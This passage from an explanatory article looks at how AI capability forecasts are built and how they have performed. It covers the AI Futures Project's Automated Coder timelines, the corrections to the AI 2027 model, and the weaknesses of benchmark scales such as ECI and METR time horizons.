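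All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the methods aren't independent. Each estimates the capability an Automated Coder needs, and the same model then projects when AI will reach it, so an error in the projected growth of compute would affect all three. The group also acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen values that fit its existing views, and Lifland looked at the simple model's results before choosing his own values.

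### How the earlier forecast did

The group has found serious mistakes in its own work. The model behind *AI 2027* left out the compute needed for experiments and didn't properly account for research becoming harder. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the years before it could fully automate coding. With Lifland's parameter values, one version predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat stronger than full automation of coding, in January 2027, while the new model of December 2025 predicted one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from giving less credit to early automation, one from modelling experiments, one from expecting slower growth in compute and staff, and one from other revised estimates. Most of the change therefore came from correcting the model rather than from new evidence about AI.

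The older model's median was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030 because he thought the model probably contained mistakes he didn't know about.

The group also compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario. By spring 2026, the group judged that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and the later update raised the estimate to roughly 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario was right about the rise of automated coding in early 2026 but wrong that China would have consolidated its AI projects by the middle of the year. It also overestimated how prominent AI would become in public opinion, which the group calls its biggest predictive error.

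This is a better record than most detailed scenarios would have, but the group graded its own predictions. The percentage depends on which predictions it includes, and the later grading dropped some older ones about benchmarks and compute. The group says its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and don't allow for governments or companies choosing to slow down, so the actual dates could be later even if the model is right.

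### Unequal units of progress

Extending a straight line also assumes that every benchmark point represents the same amount of progress, which is rarely true. If 50 of a benchmark's 200 problems depend on one technique, a model that learns the technique can gain 25 percentage points at once, which looks on the chart like a sudden leap in general ability.

The choice of scale can also change the forecast. Suppose a system scores 1, 2 and 3 in successive years and the threshold is 6. If it keeps gaining one point a year, it will reach the threshold in three more years. Squaring every score keeps the systems in the same order, but the scores become 1, 4 and 9 and the threshold becomes 36. If the latest yearly gain of 5 continues, the wait is 5.4 years. The squared scores in this example visibly curve upwards, but real data are noisier and the curve may be hard to see.

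Combining many benchmarks doesn't necessarily help, because designers tend to build tests for the same popular skills. Twenty benchmarks may therefore provide much less than twenty independent pieces of evidence. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark in two would double its weight in their method, even though no model's answers would change.

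A single scale also doesn't show what each model is good at. GPT-5.4 has an ECI of 156.5 and Opus 4.6 has 155.0, but METR estimates a 50% horizon of 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The intervals around both horizons are wide, so part of the difference may be noise. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one with images, than their overall scores predicted.

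Hours, speed-ups and dollars are easier to interpret because they measure something outside the test. They don't guarantee equal steps in difficulty either, since Nguyen and Fithian estimated that tasks barely get harder for models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The best reason to trust any scale is that its trend keeps predicting new results. The ECI has grown in a nearly straight line for about two years, which is useful evidence about the next year or so but not about the next twenty years.

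Effective compute also depends on a capability metric, because researchers have to compare models of equal capability to say that a new algorithm is worth six times as much compute. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its own model, which now shows the ECI by default instead of effective compute. Counting raw FLOP requires no such metric, but it leaves out algorithmic progress.
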